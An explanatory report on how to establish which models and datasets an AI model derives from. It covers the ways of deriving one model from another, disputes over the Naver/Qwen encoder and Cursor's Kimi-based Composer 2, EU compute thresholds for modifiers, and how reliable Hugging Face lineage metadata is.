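# Establishing which models and datasets an AI model derives from when the evidence is uncertain

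## Derivation links between models and why they matter

An AI model consists of a program, which specifies a sequence of calculations, and the numbers used in those calculations, called weights. A developer who trains a model from scratch starts with random weights and adjusts them in many small steps so that the model's outputs come closer to the training data. The trained weights are stored in a file, which is about 15 gigabytes for a language model with seven billion weights. Anyone who has the file can run the model, copy it or continue training it.

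Many developers take a model that someone else made and train it further. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) reports that Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, had 2.9 million model repositories in July 2026. The record of which models came from which depends on what uploaders choose to declare. A derivation link is a claim that one model or dataset was used to make a particular model. A base model is the model whose weights a developer started from. A derived model takes some or all of its weights, changed or unchanged, from an earlier model.

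### Ways of making one model from another

In full fine-tuning, a developer trains a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, and every weight can change. The new model inherits all of the old weights in altered form and most of the old behaviour. It does not inherit the original training data, which the second developer has often never seen, but the effects of those data on the weights remain. The changes to the weights tend to be small. Treated as one long list of numbers, the weights define a direction in a space with billions of dimensions, and Bin Adil and Aamir cite earlier research in which ordinary fine-tuning barely changed that direction.

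A low-rank adapter gets a similar result without changing the base model's weights. Suppose one of the model's weight matrices, W, is 4,096 × 4,096, or about 16.8 million numbers. The developer trains two thin matrices, B (4,096 × 16) and A (16 × 4,096), and the adapted model computes with W + BA. Together, B and A hold 131,072 numbers, less than 1% of W. A file containing only the adapter has no inherited weights, but it is useless without the base model it was trained for. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) lists this pairing of adapter and base model among the dependencies that no software tool tracks or enforces.

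The developer can also add BA into W and publish the sum as an ordinary full model. *Pramana* (2026), which describes fine-tuning language models on a classical Indian system of logic, reports both forms: a small repository with only the adapter, and another with the complete model and some compressed copies. Both came from the same training, but an examiner who finds only the small repository has no base weights to compare with those of other models, while the other repository contains a full set of weights.

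Continued pretraining is full fine-tuning on a far larger scale. Llemma, a model for mathematics, started from Meta's Llama 2 and was trained on another 750 billion tokens (word fragments) of text, 37.5% of the amount Meta used for Llama 2. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, could still tell from the weights that the two models were related. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) from the software company Cursor names the base of its commercial coding model as Kimi K2.5, a model with 1.04 trillion weights from the Chinese company Moonshot. Cursor trained it further on a mix dominated by code, and then by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training adjusts its weights to favour the attempts that score well. Cursor also added some layers that speed up the model's output, and these started from random values.

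Cursor built Composer 2 on Moonshot's Kimi. *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (The Decoder, 2026) reports that, according to Cursor employee Lee Robinson, roughly a quarter of the pretraining came from the base model. This figure measures how much of the training took place before Cursor took over. It is a poor measure of how much Composer 2 inherited from Kimi, because every weight Cursor started with, apart from the added layers, was Moonshot's.

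Quantization stores each of a model's weights with fewer bits, commonly 4 instead of 16, so that the model fits on a smaller machine. The copy has rounded versions of all its parent's weights and keeps nearly all of its behaviour, but gains no new skills. Bin Adil and Aamir compared a 4.4-gigabyte, 4-bit copy of Mistral-7B with its parent using cosine similarity, which is near 1 for weights that point the same way and near 0 for unrelated ones. The copy scored 0.998 against its parent and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape.

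Pruning makes a model smaller by removing whole layers or some of the units within each layer. The smaller model keeps the remaining weights, and the developer usually trains it further to recover lost performance. Meta pruned the eight-billion-weight Llama 3.1 to make its Llama 3.2 models with one and three billion weights, and Zhu and colleagues identified which layer of the large model each layer of the small ones came from.

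Merging needs no training and no data, only arithmetic on the weights of two or more existing models. In one common recipe, task arithmetic, the merged weights are

W = B + λ₁(W₁ − B) + λ₂(W₂ − B) + …

where B is a base model, W₁ and W₂ are fine-tuned versions of it, and each λ sets how much of that version's change to keep. With two versions and both λs at one half, B cancels out and W is their plain average. A merged model inherits weights from all its parents at once, and some mixture of their behaviour.

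Sometimes a developer reuses only part of an existing model. StripedHyena-7B has a different architecture from Mistral-7B, but Zhu and colleagues found layers that the two share. Developers routinely reuse components in models that process images. To make a language model accept images, a developer can attach a ready-made image encoder, a network that turns an image into numbers the language model can process. The combined model then has one ancestor for its language weights and another for its vision weights. One version of CLIP, an OpenAI model whose image encoder developers often reuse, accounts for 2.1% of all the Hugging Face downloads since 2020 counted in *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025).

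In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. The student learns the teacher's behaviour from these outputs without receiving any of its weights. Zhu and colleagues count a student as independent of its teacher if the student's weights started from their own random values, and Bin Adil and Aamir treat distillation as undetectable from weights. A student may also have a base model. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B is a Qwen model from Alibaba that DeepSeek fine-tuned on the answers of its own R1 model, so it has a weight link to Alibaba and a distillation link to DeepSeek.

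Links through data far outnumber links through weights, at least in the documents developers publish. In *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?*, Adhikesaven, Sun and Min (2026) used an AI agent to trace everything that went into four well-documented releases, and what had gone into each of those inputs. Of the 1,654 links that passed their check against the sources, 28 were transfers of one model's weights into another. Another 350 were operations on training data, mostly by models that generated, filtered or rewrote it. The developers of these four releases disclose an unusual amount, and the method finds only what somebody wrote down, so the true number of data links is presumably higher.

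### The derivation graph

Together, the links form a directed graph in which each model is a point and an arrow runs from each parent to each of its children. The graph has no loops, because a model cannot be its own ancestor. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) draws such graphs from the declared parents of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. One example is the family of Granite 3.1, a language model from IBM.

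The Granite family spans five generations and has 147 members, IBM's base model and its 146 descendants. The base model has eighteen children, of which thirteen are quantized copies and five are fine-tunes. Only two of the eighteen, both fine-tunes, have children of their own, so the remaining 128 models all descend from IBM's model through one of those two. One of the two has many more descendants than the other, and if its developer had not declared its parent, most of the family would have appeared unrelated to IBM.

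Granite's graph is a tree, in which every model has at most one parent. A merged model has several parents, so it doesn't fit in a tree. Hugging Face's *Model Cards* documentation lets uploaders list more than one base model and recognises four relations: fine-tune, adapter, quantized copy and merge. Pruning, borrowed components and distillation have no label, so a graph built from these records either shows them as one of the four or omits them.

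Similarity between models is a poor guide to which derives from which. Two fine-tunes of Granite will have very similar weights even if neither developer used the other's model. If a test finds them related, that is because they share an ancestor, not because one derives from the other.

Derivation chains, the sequences of links from a model back to its origins, become longer and harder to follow when the graph includes datasets as well as models. Adhikesaven and colleagues found chains of up to eight steps. One of the shorter chains ends at SmolLM3, a small language model that Hugging Face trained on FineMath, a collection of mathematical web pages. The pages were selected by a classifier that had been trained on quality ratings from Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct. SmolLM3's model card does not mention Llama.

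### Models and deployed services

Most people use AI models through a service, which is a website, an app, or a programming interface (API) that takes in text and returns text. The service combines one or more models with instructions, filters and settings that the provider can change at any time. The service's name need not correspond to any one set of weights.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes GPT-5 as a fast model, a slower reasoning model and a router that picks between them for each request, with a smaller version of each model taking over once a user reaches a usage limit. Asking which base model "GPT-5" comes from is therefore asking several questions at once. In June 2026 Anthropic, by contrast, launched two products, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 also involves a second model. When its filters flagged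 a request, for instance about cybersecurity or biology, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. According to Anthropic's later help page, *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, flagged biology requests go to Opus 5 and only those about offensive cybersecurity go to Opus 4.8. App users see a notice and a label naming the model that answered. API customers get no substitute model unless they set one up.

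Those providers announced their routing, but Cursor's customers learned from outside reports which model Composer 2 was built on, and Robinson then confirmed it. In a public reply reproduced by the software developer Simon Willison (2026), Moonshot congratulated Cursor and described the arrangement as an authorised commercial partnership. Although the link was licensed, by Moonshot's account, customers could not have identified it from the product's name.

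Replacing the advertised model outright is worse. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) lists what a provider might serve instead: a smaller sibling, a quantized copy, a fine-tuned variant or a model from another family. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) looked for such replacements among unofficial resellers of access to well-known models. They found 17 of these services in use across 187 academic papers and tested 24 endpoints (individual models on offer) at three of them. Eleven of the 24 failed a check of whether their answers resembled the advertised model's. The researchers caution that even a close match with some other model supports but does not prove a swap.

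*API-TAIL* (2026) describes two further complications. A provider can swap the model for only a fraction of requests, so most answers still come from the advertised model. Honest providers also differ, because they choose their own settings for randomness and repetition and add their own standing instructions, usually without disclosing them. A test of a service is therefore evidence about whichever model answered, under the settings used at the time.

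### Who needs the links

A licensor needs to know the derivation links between models to enforce terms that also apply to models derived from the original. For example, Meta's Llama 3 licence restricted the use of the model's weights and outputs to improve other language models. Adhikesaven and colleagues leave open whether that clause covers the quality ratings behind SmolLM3's training data, but nobody could have raised the question without knowing the links between the two models. A buyer wants to know whose model they are using and whether it is the one they paid for.

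For a regulator, derivation links matter most urgently when a defect is found in a model or dataset from which other models derive. In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory identified 1,008 instances of child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a dataset of five billion samples used to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. Many other generators derived from Stable Diffusion, and Cesarano and Monperrus note that nobody could list them all.

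Measuring how much the field depends on a few base models requires knowing which models derive from others. Longpre and colleagues counted downloads of adapted models in two ways, crediting either the adapter or the developer of the base model. Among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, the account with the largest share of downloads was lmstudio-community, with 16.4%, followed by DeepSeek with 9.6%. Because lmstudio-community mostly republishes other developers' models in quantized form, crediting downloads only to the account that hosts a model makes a repackager look like the field's leading developer.

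### False links, missed links and levels of access

An investigator can err by asserting a link between unrelated models or datasets (a false link) or by failing to detect a real, undeclared one (a missed link). OpenLLaMA's developers copied the dimensions of Meta's Llama but trained the weights independently, so an investigator who looked only at architecture would wrongly accuse them of using Llama's weights. Conversely, someone who relied on SmolLM3's model card would miss Llama's part in that model. Bin Adil and Aamir consider a false accusation the worse error and set their tool's thresholds accordingly, though a regulator tracing a dangerous model might weigh the two differently.

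The meanings of "false positive" and "false negative" depend on what a test is meant to detect. In a test for derivation, a positive result indicates a link, so a false positive is a false link. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* describes audits for substitution, in which a positive result indicates that the service does not run the advertised model. A false positive in such an audit means that the auditor has rejected a true link and accused an honest provider, while a false negative means that the auditor has missed a false link.

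A tester's access to a model strongly affects which errors they can avoid. With white-box access, the tester has the weights and can compare them number by number. Gray-box access gives only the probabilities the model assigns to pieces of text, which some APIs return with their answers. With black-box access, the tester sees only the answers.

The auditor's level of access can differ between the two models in a link. In *API-TAIL*, the auditor has the weights of the advertised model, which anyone can download, but has only returned text from the service under test. The auditor runs the advertised model locally and calculates how surprising each returned answer would be if that model had written it.

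## Deciding what counts as derived

Rules differ in what they count as a derived model. A public programme may exclude any model that contains someone else's weights, while a regulator may consider how much computing a company used to change a model. A licence may apply to every later version, however little of the original remains. An investigator therefore has to start from the rule and turn it into a claim that evidence could support or refute.

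A testable claim about derivation names the part of the model, the suspected source and the kind of link. An example is that the image encoder in the version a company submitted in December started from the weights of Qwen's image encoder. "Is this model derived from Qwen?" is too vague to test. If the rule being applied sets a threshold, the claim also needs a quantity. In two disputes from early 2026, the developers confirmed the link almost at once, and people argued about which rule, if any, it broke.

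### Newly initialised weights: Naver Cloud and Qwen

South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT runs a competition to produce national AI models that do not depend on foreign ones. According to Digital Today, the ministry's guidance defined a qualifying model as a domestic one whose developer had done everything from design to pretraining, and excluded fine-tuned versions of foreign models. The call for proposals also required that the model have no licensing issues with third parties.

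Naver Cloud, part of the internet company Naver, entered HyperCLOVA X SEED 32B Think, the only one of the five entries that could process images and sound as well as text. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Controversy Over 'From Scratch' Standards for Proprietary AI Models*, the dispute began when critics compared the weights of the model's image encoder with those of the encoder in Alibaba's Qwen. They reported a high cosine similarity and a high Pearson correlation, which measures how closely two lists of numbers rise and fall together.

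Naver confirmed that the encoder was Alibaba's. It compared the language model to a brain and the encoder to an optic nerve, and said it had its own image technology and could replace the encoder later. Critics answered that the encoder also picks out which parts of an image matter, so it does some of the brain's work. Industry sources estimated that the encoder makes up about 12% of the model's weights.

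If a rule aims to ensure control, it matters whether a developer can replace a foreign component, because a developer that can is less exposed if the supplier changes its terms. Kyung-jeon Lee, a data scientist at Kyung Hee University, told Digital Today that the programme should judge models by whether the developer has the rights and the ability to modify and run them independently. But under a rule about origin, being able to replace borrowed weights is no defence, because the submitted model still contains them.

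In early January, the ministry said it had no specific criteria for "from scratch" and that no global standard existed. On 15 January 2026, it dropped Naver Cloud for failing to meet a minimum requirement to train from newly initialised weights. The Asia Business Daily's *Naver's Unexpected Exit in First Evaluation* (2026) reports that only another team, NC AI, would have been eliminated on scores alone.

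Officials did not describe the requirement consistently. In The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race*, Vice Minister Ryu Je-myung said that a team using an open model should have reset the weights completely and rebuilt them with data it had secured itself. In the briefing transcript published as Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea's Sovereign AI Project* (2026), the ministry was asked about external encoders. It said that developers commonly use them, and that the problem was that Naver had kept the weights frozen (not updated them in training).

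These two accounts give different results for a team that fine-tunes Qwen's encoder. The team fails Ryu's test because its weights did not start from new random values, but it might pass a test that only rules out frozen weights. An investigator can recognise a frozen copy because its weights match the original's, but showing that a changed encoder started from Qwen's requires finding more similarity than unrelated encoders would have. Only training records can show how much training the team did itself.

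Naver had written in its technical report that it used an open model's weights unchanged in its video and audio encoders, so the ministry did not need to infer anything from the weights. A panel of ten outside experts read the teams' technical reports and training logs. Naver later explained that it had encoders of its own and that the borrowed share was small, but the ministry disregarded this because the evaluation was already over.

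Evaluators also faulted two other teams, Upstage and SK Telecom, for how they had credited open-source work. The ministry treated this as an ethical shortcoming and let both advance. (A separate accusation, that Upstage's Solar model copied a Chinese one, ended with an apology from the accuser.) The programme thus judged failure to credit a source separately from inheriting its weights, and of the two, only inheriting weights led to elimination.

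For the second round, the ministry promised to score teams on how much of the training they had done themselves, instead of making a yes-or-no judgment. Development began before the ministry had published the detailed criteria, and companies complained to Digital Today that they could not tell whether the technology they were contributing would conflict with those criteria. Money Today (2026) reports that by the August evaluation, the ministry had strengthened its checks on independence and agreed on the criteria with the teams.

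The outcome suggests that independence had come to cover more than weights. Money Today's *National Representative AI Second Selection* (2026) says that Motif Technologies, which joined for the second round, demonstrated independence by developing its own architecture, tokenizer (which splits text into tokens), optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the weights during training) and kernel (low-level code that runs the calculations on the chips). A developer could borrow any of these and still train newly initialised weights, so comparing weights could not confirm all of Motif's claims. The ministry eliminated Motif anyway on 18 August, apparently because users rated its model poorly.

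Naver had declined to re-enter, but it did build a replacement. *Seeing and hearing the field for ourselves* (2026), published in June, describes an image encoder with about 637 million weights that Naver says it trained from random values. This claim is about where a particular component came from, not whether it could be replaced, and anyone with the weights could test it by comparing them with those of Qwen's encoder or any other.

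### Licence terms: Cursor and Kimi

Cursor launched Composer 2 on 19 March 2026 without naming the model it started from. VentureBeat credits the discovery to a developer called Fynn, who routed Cursor's traffic through a proxy, a program that relays messages and lets its owner read them. One request contained the model identifier "accounts/anysphere/models/kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast". Anysphere makes Cursor, "k2p5" evidently stands for K2.5, and "rl" for reinforcement learning. Cursor's Lee Robinson confirmed the link to Kimi K2.5 within hours.

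An engineer can leave an old model's identifier on a new model. This identifier was better evidence than most because Cursor had no reason to show it to customers. Cursor had blocked this kind of interception for the previous model, Composer 1.5, and soon blocked it again. However, the identifier could not show how much Cursor had changed Kimi K2.5. Fynn concluded that Composer 2 was "just Kimi K2.5 with RL", but Cursor's technical report also describes a large amount of continued pretraining.

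Both VentureBeat and eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026) report Robinson's figure of about a quarter as a share of all the compute used for the final model, but The Decoder reports it as a share of pretraining.

This share makes no difference to the attribution clause in Kimi's licence, which sets no minimum for how much of the original must remain. Moonshot released K2.5 under the permissive MIT software licence with one added condition, which a reader copied out on Hacker News. The condition covers the model "or any derivative works thereof". A commercial product that uses either must prominently display the name "Kimi K2.5" in its interface if it has more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue. ScanCode LicenseDB, a catalogue of software licences, has the same clause for the earlier Kimi K2. The clause does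 not prohibit building on Kimi. "Derivative work" is a term from copyright law, so a similarity score alone is not enough to establish whether a model is one.

The derivation link is about as certain as such links get, but it remains unproven that Cursor broke this condition of the licence. Cursor reportedly had just over a million daily users, far below the user threshold, so whether the condition applied would depend on its monthly revenue. VentureBeat suggests that Cursor may not have met the attribution requirement at launch. But Moonshot described a partnership through Fireworks AI, a model-hosting company, and such an arrangement can have its own terms.

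A missed link to Moonshot's next model, K3, could have more serious consequences for a company. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, quotes the licence that Moonshot published in July 2026. A company that sells access to models as a service must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before making any commercial use of K3 or its derivative works if the company and its affiliates have together taken in more than $20 million over any twelve consecutive months. An investigator who has shown only that a product descends from "some Kimi model" therefore doesn't yet know whether its owner had to credit Moonshot on screen or sign a separate agreement.

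Kimi's clauses cover the model and its derivative works. Meta's Llama 3 licence also covered outputs, so training on Llama's answers could be a breach even if the new model used none of Llama's weights.

### Share of compute: the European Union

The EU's AI Act gives the provider of a general-purpose AI model several duties, including technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content. The Act does not specify when a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider itself. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the Commission's answer: the modification must significantly change the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indicative criterion, this is the case when

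compute used for the modification > ⅓ × compute used to train the original model.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives the same fraction, but as the specific circumstance in which a modifier becomes a provider. The guidelines treat it as an indication and require each case to be assessed individually. Neither text is binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, and it has had the power to impose fines under these rules since 2 August 2026.

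For many language models, the guidelines approximate training compute as 6 × P × D, where P is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. By this formula, training a model with 8 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens takes about 7.2 × 10²³ operations. A second company that continued training all the model's weights would reach the one-third threshold after another 5 trillion tokens. Few fine-tunes use nearly that many tokens, and the Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently meet the criterion.

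If the second company cannot find out or estimate the original compute, a fixed threshold applies instead: a third of 10²³ operations for an ordinary general-purpose model, or a third of 10²⁵ for one with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable models. In the example, this would lower the threshold from 5 trillion tokens to about 0.7 trillion, so a company modifying a model like this one is better off knowing the original compute.

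The guidelines accept compute estimates that are accurate to within 30%. If the estimates for the original model and the modification are both off by up to that much, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 0.16 to 0.56 when the reported ratio is 0.30. The documentation alone may therefore not be enough to determine who is a provider when the reported ratio is near the threshold.

If Kimi accounts for a quarter of Composer 2's compute and Cursor's training for the rest, Cursor used three times as much compute as the original training, or nine times the threshold. Cursor would then count as the provider if Composer 2 is a general-purpose model, which is open to argument. The guidelines exclude models that can do only a narrow set of tasks, and Cursor's co-founder Aman Sanger told Bloomberg that Composer 2 could not write poems or help with taxes. But the guidelines count code as text,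 and programming covers many different tasks.

A developer that becomes a provider by modifying another developer's model has to document only the modification. Its copyright policy and summary of training content likewise cover only the data it used for the modification. Anyone checking whether a particular dataset had gone into the modified model would need both developers' summaries, and could not ask for the first developer's without knowing which model had been modified.

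Derivation also affects whether a model counts as having systemic risk. The Act presumes this for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations in total, and the guidelines specify which earlier training counts towards that total. If a developer starts from existing weights or merges several models, the compute that produced those weights counts. If a developer distils a model from a teacher, the compute that trained the teacher does not count, but the compute spent generating the teacher's answers does if the resulting data are not public. This includes compute spent on answers that the developer discarded.

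For example, a developer might spend 4 × 10²⁴ operations on a model whose base took 7 × 10²⁴, for a total of 1.1 × 10²⁵, which is above the threshold. If the developer conceals the base and the link is missed, the model appears to be well below the threshold and is not subject to the rules for systemic risk. If the developer had instead distilled a new model from the same earlier model, the total could correctly remain below the threshold, however similar the two models' answers were.

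### Statistical independence

Researchers who compare weights use a statistical definition, with no licence or compute threshold. Their null hypothesis, the assumption the test tries to reject, is that the weights of two models are statistically independent. This holds when each developer started from separately drawn random values and neither used the other's weights. Zhu and colleagues calculate how often independently trained models would be at least as similar as the two in question, and they reject independence if that would almost never happen.

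Under this definition, a distilled student can be independent of its teacher, and two models trained separately on the same data can be independent of each other. A finding of independence therefore does not rule out distillation, nor does it show that a developer complied with a licence that restricts the use of outputs.

The Korean minimum requirement comes closest to the statistical definition, provided that the investigator tests each component separately. Naver's model could combine a language network trained from scratch with an encoder copied from Qwen, and a result for one would not apply to the other. But Ryu also wanted teams to use data they had secured themselves, so a model trained on Qwen's answers from new random weights could pass the statistical test and still fall short of his standard. Finding no similarity with Qwen also would not show that a team had started from scratch,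 because the weights might come from a model that nobody had compared.

Rejecting independence between two models is not enough for a licensor, because the similarity may come from a shared ancestor. This hardly matters for the Korean requirement, since a team that took its weights from the shared ancestor did not initialise them anew either. Once the investigator has established the link, the European criterion requires a different kind of evidence, because similarity between weights does not measure the compute used to change them.

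| Rule | Kind of link it turns on | Evidence that could show it |
|---|---|---|
| Korean programme's minimum requirement | Weights in any component that the team did not initialise anew | Technical reports and training logs; comparison of weights, component by component |
| EU one-third criterion | Inherited weights, plus the amount of further training | Compute records or estimates for both the original and the modification |
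| EU systemic-risk threshold | Inherited or merged weights, but not a distillation teacher's | Compute records for every model whose weights went in |
| Kimi K2.5 attribution clause | Use of the model or a derivative work in a large commercial product | Model identifiers, weights or an admission; user and revenue figures; any separate agreement |
| Llama 3 clause on outputs | Training on the model's answers | Training-data records; tests of the new model's outputs |
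| Statistical independence | Weights that do not come from separate random starts | Comparison of weights |

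## Reading what developers declare

The developer's own statement is usually the easiest evidence of a derivation link to obtain. On Hugging Face, developers declare these links in a model card, a base-model tag, a configuration file and a licence field, all of which anyone can read without downloading the weights.

### What each record contains

A model card is a text file, README.md, that describes the model, its intended uses, its training data and its test results. It opens with structured fields that Hugging Face uses to generate most of the tags on the model's page. The uploader types these fields in, or the training software adds them at upload. Cards are optional, according to Hugging Face's *Building a model card*.

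The base_model field holds the name of the parent's repository, such as HuggingFaceH4/zephyr-7b-beta. Hugging Face infers which of its four relations to the parent applies, such as fine-tune or merge, unless the uploader specifies one.

The configuration file, config.json, gives the model's architecture and dimensions, such as the number of layers and the size of the vocabulary. Hugging Face's Transformers library needs this file to build the network before it loads the weights. A model with the wrong dimensions often fails to load, so the architecture entries are the part of the record least likely to be wrong. The file may also have a "_name_or_path" entry, which records where the software found the starting weights. For a chatbot called rockchatbot, this is microsoft/DialoGPT-small. But *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (Ajibode,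 Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) reports that the entry often holds the path of a temporary folder, such as /tmp/tmp9vq9eg_x.

The licence field holds only a label, and the repository may not contain the licence text itself. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, checked 4,077 models labelled with one of three common permissive licences and found that 95.8% lacked the full text. This matters to an investigator because the text usually comes with a copyright notice that names the original owner. Even among models trained on datasets that had both the text and the notice, only 27.59% kept the notice.

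Hugging Face's documentation doesn't describe anyone checking a declared parent. Its staff sometimes propose missing tags, so a tag can come from someone who had no part in the training. In *Add base_model metadata*, an employee, davanstrien, proposed one for another developer's model, and the owner accepted it. The company has also used a derivation link to enforce a licence. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) describes how staff removed a fine-tuned singing model of Xi Jinping because its political use broke the licence of one of its components.

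### How much developers declare

Laufer and colleagues requested the card of each of their 1.86 million models and found 1,247,149 cards (67%), though the shortest had 11 characters. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues, 2025) puts the share of models without a card at over 50% in one passage and over 60% in another. Laufer and colleagues' figure is probably more reliable because it comes from a direct count.

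Wei, Kang and colleagues (2026) present the largest lineage network in *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community*. They collected the records of 2,556,240 models on 3 February 2026 and found a usable parent for 750,495, or about 29%. The other 71% include models trained from random weights, which have no parent to declare. A blank field doesn't distinguish these from models whose uploader left the parent out.

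Developers document popular models far better than the rest. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most downloaded models. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) ran an automatic documentation tool on 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each. The table compares their results with figures for the whole site. Two of those figures come from earlier audits cited in *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026).

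| What the record includes | All models | Popular models |
|---|---|---|
| A card | 67% (Laufer and colleagues) | 99.6% of the top 500 (Chae and colleagues) |
| A parent | 29% (Wei and colleagues) | – |
| A licence | 35% (*Don't Trust the Label*) | 73% of those with over 100 downloads (Erfan and colleagues); 85% of the top 500 (Chae and colleagues) |
| A training dataset | 7.1% (*Don't Trust the Label*) | 39% of those with over 100 downloads (Erfan and colleagues) |

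Chae and colleagues report that, even for the top 500 models, developers rarely disclose in any standard way that another model generated training data or served as a teacher.

A model card with no base-model tag may still name the parent in its text. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) describes a test on 2,055 models, nearly all fine-tunes, whose cards had lost their structured fields. A simple program listed the model names in each card in order of appearance. The true parent was on the list for 54.3% of the models and first on the list for 54.2%, so if a card mentioned the parent, it almost always named it first. However, all of these models had a known parent, and a developer who wants to hide one will presumably leave it out of the text too.

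Card text is also becoming less informative. Laufer and colleagues found that a derived model's card is on average about half as long as its parent's, and that about 30% of derived models have cards with a phrase such as "automatically generated". Most of this text seems to come from training software templates. Cards written by language models may also be inaccurate. In *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026), 54.17% of the generated cards were fully correct, and the tool tended to fill gaps with plausible statements that nobody could verify.

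### Combining the fields

Wei and colleagues took each model's parent from its base-model tag. If the tag was missing, they checked the adapter's configuration, then the card's own fields. This order fills gaps, but they never compared two fields for the same model, so they couldn't tell from this method how often the fields disagree. They then removed links from a model to itself and links whose type they couldn't determine, which left 685,139 models and 682,785 links.

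Ajibode and colleagues studied 317,133 language models from January 2025. They started with each model's configuration file and used the card's base_model field when the file's entry was missing or incomplete. They observed no discrepancies where both named a parent. This consistency doesn't show that the records are correct, because the same person or program may have filled in both. The researchers found some entry for 93.46% of the models, but many entries were temporary folders or matched no public model in the collection, and only 150,951 parent–child pairs remained.

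To determine the type of derivation, they searched the configuration, then the tags, then the model's name for words such as "lora", "4bit" or "merged". If the configuration or tags pointed to several types, they kept the one that changes the model most. If the name pointed to several, they kept the last one, because uploaders usually add each new change at the end. They would therefore classify DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B-bnb-4bit as a quantized copy based on its name, but as a distilled model if the same clues were in its tags. The model is both distilled and quantized, so a record that allows only one type omits the other.

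### Licences that change between parent and child

Laufer and colleagues compared licences across 320,065 declared parent–child links and found that the child's licence differed from the parent's in 14.98% of them. Most changes were from restrictive to permissive licences. For example, Google's Gemma licence requires anyone who passes on a derived model to include a copy of the Gemma agreement, but uploaders who replace the licence most often choose Apache-2.0 or MIT, which don't require that copy.

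Licence terms disappear even more often between datasets and models. Share-alike licences require derivatives to keep the same terms, but *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that only 3.9% of share-alike datasets led to a model with a share-alike licence. *Don't Trust the Label* follows 232,270 chains from a dataset through a model to an application, and 62.3% of them include at least one item with no declared licence. The widely used model all-MiniLM-L6-v2 has an Apache-2.0 label, but of the 21 training datasets it lists, nine have no declared licence and three have share-alike terms. The studies compare only labels and do not determine whether a model is legally a derivative of its training data.

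About one in seven declared links involves a change of licence, so a licence mismatch is only weak evidence against a link. An unusual licence carried over from a parent is stronger evidence for one. If a model has a Llama 3.1 licence label and no declared parent, it probably came from Llama 3.1 or its outputs, since its developer would otherwise have little reason to accept Meta's terms.

### Common faults and their signs

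Sometimes a developer doesn't name the parent model. In March 2026, the Japanese company Rakuten (2026) released Rakuten AI 3.0, which it said drew on "the best from the open source community". Within a day, developers had found the model type "deepseek_v3" in its configuration file, and the technology site kocpc reports a matching architecture entry. *中国模型，全球底座* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 字母榜, reports that Rakuten had replaced DeepSeek's MIT licence file with its own Apache 2.0 licence and later added a notice acknowledging DeepSeek's copyright. The configuration alone would show only a shared architecture, as with OpenLLaMA and Llama, but the licence change and the notice greatly strengthen the evidence that Rakuten's model derives from DeepSeek's.

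A model's name and size can also reveal its parent. 字母榜 reports that the Saudi company Humain launched Humain M3 in September 2026 as a "100% Saudi Model". Readers noticed that it had the same suffix as MiniMax's M3 and the same number of weights, 428 billion, with 23 billion active at a time. The person who had announced it then confirmed that MiniMax's model was the base. *Saudi firm launches LLM based on Chinese AI model* (Liu, 2026) reports that by 4 September the company itself was describing the model as built on MiniMax-M3. Since developers revise their statements, an investigator should save dated copies and read the repository's history as well as its current files.

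A developer may name the right family but the wrong generation. There seems to be no study of how often this happens. Rakuten's configuration points to an architecture that DeepSeek has used for several releases. A user who merged Rakuten's model with another, TylorShine, in *RAI-3.0-R1-VECTOR*, assumed that the base was the release called V3-0324 and used this recipe:

merged model = DeepSeek-R1-0528 + (RakutenAI-3.0 − DeepSeek-V3-0324).

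If Rakuten had started from a different release, the difference in brackets would include some of DeepSeek's changes as well as Rakuten's. A developer may have named the wrong generation if the licence label belongs to another one, since Llama 2, 3, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3 each have their own, or if the declared parent is newer than its child. Hugging Face's creation dates don't help with models uploaded before 2 March 2022, because the site gave them all that date.

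An uploader can also republish someone else's model unchanged under a new name. None of Hugging Face's four relations describes an exact copy, so the copy will probably appear as a fine-tune if the uploader declares the original and as a base model otherwise. Identical weight files have the same hash, a short code computed from a file's contents, so a copy is easy to confirm once the investigator has a candidate for the original. A matching configuration is not enough to confirm a copy, since parent and child had exactly the same set of configuration entries in 31.4% of Ajibode and colleagues' pairs.

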